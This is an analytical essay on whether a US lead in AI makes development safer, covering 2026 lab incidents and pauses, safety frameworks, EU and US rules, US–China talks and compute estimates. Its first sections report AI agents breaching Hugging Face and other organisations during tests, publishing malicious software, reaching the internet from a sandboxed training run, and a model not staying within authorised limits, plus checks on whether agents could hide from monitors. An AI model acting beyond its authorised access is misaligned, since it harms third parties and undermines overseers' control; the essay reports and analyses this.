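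Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of them could have triggered an earlier response. It says the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board or grasp its significance when they restarted the tests. Such a failure of communication can happen in a company that isn't in a hurry, so the episode doesn't prove that competition made OpenAI careless. It does count against the idea that a national lead produces care by itself, because OpenAI restarted the tests after two days even though no Chinese laboratory was close enough to force it to.

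The breach also happened during testing, with a model that no customer could buy. A laboratory with a lead has more time to prepare for such an attack, but it has no other laboratory's mistakes to learn from.

### Incidents at other laboratories

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, in which three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some dating back to April. A malicious software package that Mythos 5 had published ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. Many of these were presumably much less serious than a break-in.

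OpenAI reviewed its models' activity after July and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Those actions could range from stray login attempts to serious intrusions. Even so, OpenAI's agents had clearly acted outside its control in cases other than the Hugging Face breach.

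### What the companies held back

Both companies responded with pauses, which vary a good deal in length and scope.

| Company | What it held back | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The research model behind most of the breach | Hugging Face breach | All training and use stopped on 25 July |
| OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models | Hugging Face breach | Two weeks in August; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
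| Anthropic | Outside cyber tests and riskier training environments | Breaches during its own tests | Several weeks in summer |
| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in internal safety tests | Planned for October, then shelved |
| Anthropic | Main training of its next model | No incident, according to Anthropic | At least six weeks, from November to January |

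OpenAI's September training pause is the best documented. An agent in a training run that was supposed to have no internet access reached another company's chatbot, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. OpenAI had already reduced its models' external connections after the July breach, but kept some for purposes such as logging. During the pause, it had its own agents attack the research environment, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a connection. OpenAI patched these and now trains its most capable models without live internet access.

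The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it found no route that agents could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This is reassuring about the monitors, but OpenAI was judging its own work, and METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in its systems. The pause was evidently useful, since it turned up flaws that the first round of repairs had missed.

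OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, still gave it as an example of a model the company was holding back. It also says that OpenAI now demands stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training, and that this slows its releases. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training by trial and reward, though it called fully rigorous documentation of this kind an aspiration.

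Anthropic's latest delay is different because, according to Amodei, it was proactive and no security incident prompted it (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). On 30 November, he announced that the company had put off its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The next generation had to meet a higher safety standard than the company could yet offer. Dozens of engineers moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*). Smaller research runs continued, which makes up for some of the lost time. Amodei said that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

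Anthropic's delay is the best evidence in 2026 that a leading American laboratory will give up some of its lead for safety without an accident forcing it to. Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, so it had public investors who might object to the delay. But the delay also helps its reputation as the careful company, which is how it markets itself. Outsiders can't yet tell how much the delay cost or whether it made the next model safer.

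### Rivals in the written rules

Earlier in the year, Anthropic had made its promise to pause conditional on its lead over competitors. Older versions of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to pause if it could not make a dangerous model safe. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic no longer promises to pause when it lacks a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). If it has such a lead, under the policy it should "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it loses that lead.

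Anthropic's reason was that a pause by one careful company could make the world less safe. Developers with weaker protections would carry on and set the pace, it argued, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

OpenAI had adopted a related clause in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It reasoned that once such a system is available, the danger exists whatever OpenAI does, so its own safeguards can prevent less of the harm. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge any adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's.

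The two provisions do different things. Anthropic's limits how long it will stop, and OpenAI's could lower the safeguards on a model it releases.

There is a reasonable case for both clauses. A promise to stop regardless of what others do might do little good if a less careful company then takes the lead, and a company that expects to break such a promise under pressure may do better not to make it. The clauses do, though, give the least careful developer influence over everyone else. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the rival that triggers its clause, but its safeguards could still fall well below its usual standard. Both clauses cover American as well as foreign rivals, so xAI, which got an F in the Future of Life Institute's index, could provide an excuse to invoke them as easily as DeepSeek.

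Anthropic's new rule closely resembles Armstrong and colleagues' race model, in which a leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The rule would oblige Anthropic to be more careful if it had a longer lead over its competitors, including those in California. Supporters of an American lead could say that this proves them right, but an American lead over other countries would not put Anthropic further ahead of its Californian competitors.

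### Whom the companies are racing

That lead is usually short. By Epoch AI's count, the top place on its Capabilities Index changed hands 17 times from February 2024 to June 2026, and a company held it for a median of about seven weeks. The top models were all American until at least December 2025, so almost all of these changes were from one American company to another. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, about four times as long as a company typically held first place.

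The race model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If full precautions added a year, a seven-week lead would allow a company a safety level of only 0.13 at maximum enmity, compared with 0.58 for the seven-month national lead. American companies probably mind losing to one another much less than the two governments do, partly because a company that falls to second place may be first again within months. With enmity at 0.3, the same seven weeks would allow a safety level of 0.45. Domestic competition may therefore be less dangerous than the short lead suggests, but no single company can use the country's seven-month lead for precautions.

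For the same reason, a pause by one company sets the country back less than it sets back the company. Anthropic's six-week delay is nearly as long as a typical stay at the top of the index, but only about a fifth as long as the American lead over China. It may not reduce that lead at all if OpenAI and Google keep working. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September was about a twentieth as long as the national lead. Fear of losing the race to China is therefore a weak objection to pauses of this length, although it would be a stronger objection to a long halt at every American laboratory.

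The companies' statements mix the race between countries with the race between companies. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But when he describes what Anthropic has lost by being cautious, he mentions revenue and parts of its commercial lead. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warns that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI says its September pause hurt its competitive position, and it wants common standards so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. In September, Altman told staff that he might try to arrange a voluntary pause with rival laboratories, but Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises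 it's being responsible*, reported that agreement could be difficult.

Anthropic's waiting period gives a rough idea of what a company will do alone. The company now waits 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The two rules may not cover exactly the same models, and Anthropic calls its own version an experiment. Still, the wait he proposes for everyone is at least four times as long as Anthropic's own, and competition is the obvious explanation.

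Competition can also push companies towards safety. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is his account of his own company's influence, but it is plausible in an industry where a few skilled people are so valuable. He admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and that a company can set an example without being first, though less effectively. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence and so encourages others to race too, while the safety standard it sets for others is far too low. He also thinks that Anthropic makes short-term sacrifices to do the right thing only some of the time. Its record in 2026 fits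 that description. In February it weakened its promise to pause, and in November it delayed its next model without an incident forcing it to.

### The missing Chinese counterpart

Supporters of an American lead can fairly reply that OpenAI published a long report on its own failure, let outsiders investigate, stopped training and shelved a model. No Chinese laboratory is known to have done anything comparable. The closest case is Z.ai's two-week delay with GLM-5.3.

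Some of the difference is certainly due to transparency. Under China's reporting rules, a breach could lead to a full investigation that outsiders never hear about. American disclosure was not entirely voluntary. Hugging Face had published its account before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and once the two companies had matched the stolen credentials, OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent, though it didn't have to publish so much detail.

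There may also be no known break-ins by Chinese models because those models are weaker. Even Kimi K3 usually failed to finish UK AISI's simulated network attack, and an agent that fails such a test is less likely to break into a real company by accident. The incidents that Colville found in Chinese technical papers suggest that Chinese models share the underlying behaviour, but they may not yet be capable enough for it to do serious harm to others.

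Outsiders are more likely to notice a breach than a pause. If a Chinese laboratory's agents had done to a foreign company what OpenAI's did to Hugging Face, the victim would probably have noticed, although it might not have known whom to blame. No such case is known, which is modest evidence that nothing on that scale has happened. Pausing a training run for two weeks leaves no victim and little trace, so the lack of known Chinese pauses is very weak evidence that there have been none. The American companies have shown that they will sometimes pause and tell the public about it. There is no comparable evidence on whether Chinese companies would do the same, and that is a reason to prefer a leader whose failures outsiders can examine.

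## Who writes the rules for AI: the United States, the European Union and China

In 2026 the United States had the world's best models and few binding federal rules for them, so American laboratories mostly decided for themselves when to pause. The European Union had binding rules but no leading laboratory. This suggests that the country that leads in AI does not automatically set the norms for everyone. A lead helps with some ways of influencing other countries' rules, but most depend more on other things, such as a large market or a law that other governments want to copy.

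### Six ways to influence other countries

Drexel's three models describe how norms spread through power, products or negotiation. They can be divided further into at least six ways a country can influence how others build and use AI.

| Route | How it works | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Market access | Foreign companies must follow a country's rules to sell there | A market too valuable to give up |
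| Exported products | Users abroad get the limits and habits that the developer built in | Products that are good enough, cheap and available |
| Technical standards | Engineers from many countries agree on specifications | Experts, good proposals and allies |
| Treaties | Governments promise each other to follow the same rules | Partners who agree |
| Imitation | Other governments copy a law | A law that exists and seems to work |
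| Conditions on chips | A supplier sells hardware only to buyers who accept its terms | A lead in compute |

Only conditions on chips clearly require a lead, and that lead is in compute, not in model capability. Exported products need some technical strength, but they don't have to be the best. The strongest models are American, yet Perplexity, an American AI search company, lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot, as Ding points out in ChinAI.

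A lead in AI could help a country negotiate a treaty, because other countries want its technology, and it certainly helps a country prevent one. For example, an agreement on frontier AI that left out the United States would not cover most of the important laboratories.

### Europe's rules without a leading laboratory

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts duties on developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. All these developers must publish a summary of their training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk have extra duties. They must test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses systemic risk. These duties began to apply in August 2025. Since August 2026 the European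 Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The law professor Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules can change what companies do elsewhere. She argues that it happens under five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be stricter than other countries'. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. And following one standard everywhere must be cheaper for a company than making a separate version of its product for Europe.

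Frontier safety testing seems to meet the last condition well. A developer that has tested a model for help with biological weapons has no reason to train a second, untested model for users outside Europe. Rules about what a chatbot may say are easier to confine to one region, because a company can add a filter for users there. So Europe's testing rules should influence other countries more than its content rules. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, and has more reason to do so as the rules get more expensive to follow.

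Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The first list of signatories, published the next month, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was on the list. A company that doesn't sign still has to obey the Act, but must find another way to show that it does.

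Signing the EU's code of practice is weak evidence that a company has changed its practices. The Future of Life Institute graded Meta's safety framework above xAI's, although xAI had signed the code's safety chapter and Meta had not. The fuller frameworks that American developers published as compliance deadlines approached are better evidence that EU rules influence companies abroad, but some of those deadlines were American. Europe did not originate the practice, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had safety frameworks before the AI Act's duties applied, but it probably made these documents more complete and harder to abandon.

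There is less evidence that Europe has changed what Chinese developers do. A company that releases its model weights for free earns little in Europe, so it would lose little by ignoring European rules. The European Commission would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no European office. The threat of losing access to the European market therefore gives Europe little influence over the open-weight models that make up most of China's AI presence abroad.

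The Act's focus on models that developers put on the European market also limits its reach. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach was never meant for release and may have been outside the Act's scope.

Europe has influenced other governments too. In *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression*, Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2025) note that a bill under debate in Brazil has requirements for high-risk systems similar to the EU's. They see this as a problem because vague requirements may lead companies to block lawful speech to be safe. Europe has this influence without a leading laboratory, so the Act contradicts the claim that only the leader can set norms. It doesn't show that Europe could set them for a developer willing to leave its market.

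### The leader's preference for voluntary rules

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI in general. The Associated Press reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These would be useful if the companies took them seriously, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. American companies had already weakened earlier safety promises, which is a reason to doubt that this one will last once it becomes expensive to follow.

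The Trump administration has opposed binding international rules more consistently than it has promoted any of its own. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management, but didn't say who should manage them.

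Binding duties in the United States therefore come mainly from the states. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has its own legislation. Unlike the European Union, California is home to many of the leading laboratories, so it could regulate how they train and test models as well as what they sell.

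The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama describe an executive order that calls for a "minimally burdensome" national framework, creates a task force to challenge state laws in court, and restricts federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers too onerous. There are good reasons to want one national rule, since companies that must satisfy many legislatures may spend their effort on paperwork. Some state laws also restrict speech, and a federal judge struck down a California law on political deepfakes. But the administration is challenging state laws without a binding federal safety law to replace them.

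Supporters of American leadership have two good replies. The first is that refusing to regulate also sets a norm. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, who work for a free-speech research centre at Vanderbilt University, compared AI policies in six jurisdictions and ranked the United States first for protecting free expression and China last. Someone who cares most about political freedom could reasonably want the American approach to spread, even if it includes no safety law. The second is that American companies can set norms when their government doesn't. Safety frameworks began as a practice at American companies, and legislators in Europe and California later built on it.

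The second reply supports a weaker claim than the one politicians make. It shows that leading companies can supply good ideas for rules, which is some reason to want careful companies at the frontier, but it doesn't show that their country will adopt those ideas or ask anyone else to. When the leading country refuses to set safety norms, its lead mostly gives it the power to stop others from agreeing on them. This is hard to reconcile with Bessent's warning about letting any other country set the global standard, unless he wants there to be no binding standard.

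### China's proposals and the spread of its models

China published its Global AI Governance Action Plan on 26 July 2025, three days after the White House released its own plan. The Chinese plan describes AI as a "public good for the international community". China also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026 Xi Jinping offered to help developing countries build AI capabilities and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He later proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that also includes Brazil, Russia and India.

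These offers appeal to governments that can't build frontier models and don't want to depend on American companies. They also suit China, because a country that is behind in AI gains from open technology and from rules that every country helps to write, just as a leader gains from avoiding commitments.

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama believe China is already ahead in shaping global AI governance, even though other countries lead in models. If so, the leadership argument is backwards, because a country that trails in models is setting the rules. But their evidence is mostly about what China has proposed and how it governs its own companies. They don't show that other countries have accepted its proposals.

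China's record in standards bodies is a reason for caution about such predictions. In 2019 Huawei and other Chinese organisations proposed New IP, a redesign of the internet's basic protocols, at the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. Western governments and engineers objected that it would make it easier for states to control the internet, and the union did not adopt it. Huawei was then the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, but it still needed others to agree before a standard could be approved.

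Chinese models have spread much further than Chinese rules. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face found that Chinese models made up about 17% of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16% for American models. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one company may download a model many times while another serves millions of people from a single copy. They also leave out ChatGPT, Claude and other closed models, which people can't download.

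In January 2026, Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's share of use at 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. DeepSeek's use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. Microsoft sells competing products, but the pattern is believable because DeepSeek is free and American AI companies don't offer their services in some of these countries. Price and availability seem to have mattered more than who had the best model. An American lead in capability would win few users in Belarus, Cuba and Russia unless American companies were willing and allowed to serve those countries.

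### Whether exported AI exports a political system

Some fear that countries that adopt Chinese AI will also import Chinese censorship and surveillance. Censorship can spread fairly directly, because Chinese rules on generative AI cover training data as well as answers. According to Ge Chen, a legal scholar cited by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, developers effectively have to exclude material that the Communist Party considers politically sensitive. A user in Kenya who asks such a model about Tibet may therefore get an answer shaped by Chinese law.

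Christopher Yoo and Alex Mueller, two scholars of internet governance whom Ding quotes in ChinAI, respond to a similar fear about internet infrastructure. They call it "soft-technological determinism", the belief that a technology pushes societies towards a particular kind of politics. Like Drexel, they note that the internet did not liberate China, despite American hopes. They argue that an internet built for state control should be just as unlikely to make other countries repressive, unless their governments have already embraced authoritarianism. Ding applies this argument to AI. He takes surveillance seriously, but thinks it is a big leap from China keeping pace in AI to authoritarian repression taking hold worldwide.

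The comparison of policies in different countries gives Yoo and Mueller some support. The restrictions that worry Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama in democracies arose within those democracies and did not need China as a model. Brazilian authorities temporarily blocked the social network X in 2024 in a dispute over accounts that they said spread misinformation about an election. European law requires companies to reduce "negative effects on society as a whole".

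But Yoo and Mueller make an exception for governments that are already authoritarian. Such a government may already want to repress people, but it can still import better tools for doing so. The economists Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman found in 2023 that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of unrest. They saw no such pattern in AI imports from the United States. The purchases coincided with a decline in political institutions, though a government that was already cracking down might have bought the equipment for that reason. Even if Yoo and Mueller are right that Chinese technology doesn't turn democracies into autocracies, it could still leave people living under autocracies worse off.

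AI models also differ from cables and routers because they write messages instead of just carrying them. DeepSeek's censorship is partly in its weights, so it can reach a foreign user whose government had no part in it and doesn't want it. A business can choose another model or try to retrain this one. Perplexity once offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 with extra training to remove the censorship. Smaller companies and schools may lack the skill or money to retrain a model.

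The worry about Chinese models is reasonable for particular answers and particular buyers, but the case that they will make a country authoritarian is much weaker. The same reasoning casts doubt on the hope that American models will make countries democratic. An autocrat can use an American model to monitor dissidents unless the developer stops him. Anyone who wants American AI to spread democratic norms abroad has to say which limits the companies will build in and how they will enforce them.

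### What the US–China dialogue shows about a lead

Some supporters of an American lead, including Anthropic, expect it to make China more willing to negotiate. The talks that began in 2026 are a first test of that expectation, although the American lead was shorter than the one Anthropic wants.

On 24 September, China's Commerce Ministry said that Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Bessent had held their first talks on AI as part of trade negotiations in New York, according to Wallstreetcn. During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

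The two governments described the agreement almost identically except for its name. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the White House said both leaders had agreed on the American term. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, didn't use it. The United States leads in AI but could not get China to adopt its term, even though the name is a trivial matter.

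If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, a quick explanation through the incident channel might keep Beijing from treating the break-in as an attack by Washington. But by mid-November, the public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel also depends on each government knowing about incidents at its own laboratories, and even the laboratories can be slow to recognise them.

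Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must be involved in any major military action, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA, which the US government funds, reported that no written statement from the talks included this. China's foreign ministry spoke of preventing AI risks and keeping the technology under human control, but mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech article raises the question of whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

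The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the second round of the dialogue was set for 27 November. Neither side seems to have published any results by early December.

The argument that the American lead led China to negotiate rests mainly on timing. China agreed to talk while it was behind and while the United States was restricting its access to chips. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions, including on computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Xi still met Trump three days later, so talks can evidently continue under such pressure, at least for a while.

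But American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American lead has been roughly the same length, on average, since 2023, so it can't easily explain why a regular dialogue began in 2026. More capable models, a summer of incidents and a trade truce that both presidents wanted to preserve are at least as plausible explanations. China's willingness to discuss AI was also hardly a concession, because it had been asking for international cooperation on the subject for years.

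The United States has been reluctant too. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he didn't want to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A lead can give the other side a reason to want an agreement, but it can also hinder one if it makes the leading country unwilling to give anything up.

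The lead in chips gives Washington something more concrete to trade. But the restrictions Bessent described concern who can get computing power, not whether they test their models. He said Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chip they can buy with a licence, because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was probably many years behind. If China is determined to do without American chips, it will be hard to influence by setting conditions on their sale.

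The chip limits also cause resentment. On 1 December China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of using them to suppress Chinese AI, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. The ministry also objected to American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups over alleged theft of trade secrets, Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'* reported. This fits Ding's warning that controls undermine cooperation, though the controls haven't ended the talks. The AI dialogue developed alongside a trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

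A more demanding test would be whether Beijing accepts a burdensome duty. Abiri, writing in Caixin on 24 November, proposed that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Bessent had said he expected them to exchange good practice on testing models before release, which is a start. Compulsory measures have some support in China. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, the Chinese AI policy expert Gong Ke suggested safety standards and mandatory incident reporting like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. But Washington could hardly ask Beijing to make pre-release testing compulsory while leaving it voluntary for American companies.

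## Would slowing American AI hand the lead to China?

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called on AI companies to pace their development of frontier AI. They would still train new models, but would work below maximum speed so that safety work could keep up. He argued for acting now because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misbehaving agents would do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

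His plan has three steps.

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way.
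3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. For China, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, he proposed four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

Amodei still thinks that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. He also argued that if democracies slow down by themselves and lose more time than their lead, Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them.

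Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported that President Trump called the efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead. In China, the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and China Daily called it a "self-serving bid for profit". Karpf (2026), an American critic, made a milder version of China Daily's complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noting that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed to slow everyone down.

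Only Trump's objection bears on leadership. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes his former AI adviser David Sacks as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts." Whether every month counts depends on how much Chinese laboratories rely on American models to make progress. If they would advance at the same speed without American models to learn from, a seven-month American delay would use up a seven-month lead. If they advance largely by following American laboratories, they would slow down too.

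### What the lead rests on

The main American advantage is compute, but estimates of its size differ by a factor of more than four. The highest is from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, and ChinaTalk used it in a December 2026 analysis of pacing. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, gives two lower estimates. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives one in between.

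| Source | What it compares | US compute for each unit of Chinese compute |
|---|---|---|
| IFP, in ChinaTalk | Top American laboratories with Chinese ones | about 16 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Total AI compute in each country | about 10 |
| Parrack | Total AI compute in each country | about 9 |
| Parrack | One leading American laboratory with a Chinese counterpart | about 3.5 |

IFP's figure compares laboratories and includes the chips Chinese laboratories rent abroad, whereas the figures of 9 and 10 compare whole countries. Some of a country's chips are used by companies that don't build frontier models, so the two kinds of ratio needn't match. The figures of 3.5 and 16 are harder to reconcile with each other. Nobody outside China knows exactly how many chips its companies have smuggled or rented, so large errors are likely.

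Export controls affect these ratios far more than safety rules do. Astral Codex Ten cites IFP projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. The United States would add 31 times as much as China if there were no smuggling, 10 times as much with smuggling at the usual rate, and only about twice as much if Washington let Nvidia sell its advanced chips to China freely. Washington has since been open to selling Nvidia's H200, but Beijing has avoided the chip, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. The US bureau that polices smuggling had only about $50 million a year for work on chips. The Trump administration has held back from harsher measures, partly because China could respond by restricting rare earths, metals that American missiles and drones need.

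Chinese companies have had a bigger loophole in renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The American rule against this took effect on 19 November 2026, and some operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* reports that Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was already late and could slip into 2027. If Moonshot lost all its overseas compute, its major releases could come more than a year apart instead of six months. These predictions come from unnamed people, some close to the companies, who may want to show that the controls hurt.

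Chinese labs make up for some of their shortage of compute by following American ones. ChinaTalk compares the Chinese labs to cyclists who ride behind the leader to save energy. Distillation is the best-known method. In February, Anthropic reported about 16 million exchanges with its models by Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for about 13 million of them, mostly to learn how Anthropic's models write code. In September, a campaign linked to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges. Moonshot denies that distillation produced Kimi K3's gains, and China's Commerce Ministry says that many AI companies use the technique.

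Followers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months after the leaders did, copy methods that already work, or steal secrets. Curbs on distillation would therefore remove only part of the benefit of following.

### From compute to months

IFP turns the compute advantage into a lead in time by looking at how model capability has grown with compute. It estimates that 16 times as much compute should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's own distillation experiments, that distillation wins back about 6.5 months for the Chinese laboratories. This leaves

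13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months,

which is close to the average gap of seven months that Epoch AI measured.

The predicted gap matches the measured lead less well than it seems to. ChinaTalk's analyst thinks all forms of following combined are worth more than 6.5 months, which would shrink the predicted gap. He also thinks the true lead is about two months longer than the measured one because American companies hold models back. A nine-month lead plus at least 6.5 months of following comes to at least 15.5 months, so compute alone would have to be worth more than 13 months.

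The other compute ratios fit worse. At 9 to 1, the same method gives an American lead of about ten months from compute, which falls to less than four after subtracting the effect of distillation. At 3.5 to 1, it puts China slightly ahead, which is plainly wrong. Either those ratios are too low for this purpose, or a doubling of compute is worth more than 3.25 months, or distillation is worth less than 6.5. The calculation can roughly compare policies, but it isn't precise enough to plan a slowdown to the month.

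### A release delay and a cut in research compute

ChinaTalk compares two ways American companies could slow down. They could limit what goes into research, for example by using less compute. Or they could keep building at full speed but hold each model for six more months of safety tests before releasing it. ChinaTalk doesn't count the second as pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the laboratories.

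If American models were released six months later, Chinese laboratories would have older American models to learn from. The table starts from a seven-month gap, leaves out models that companies already hold back, and varies how much of the six-month delay carries over to the Chinese laboratories.

| Share of the delay passed on | Gap between released models | Gap between the best American model in private and the best Chinese one |
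|---|---|---|
| All | 7 months | 13 months |
| Half | 4 months | 10 months |
| None | 1 month | 7 months |

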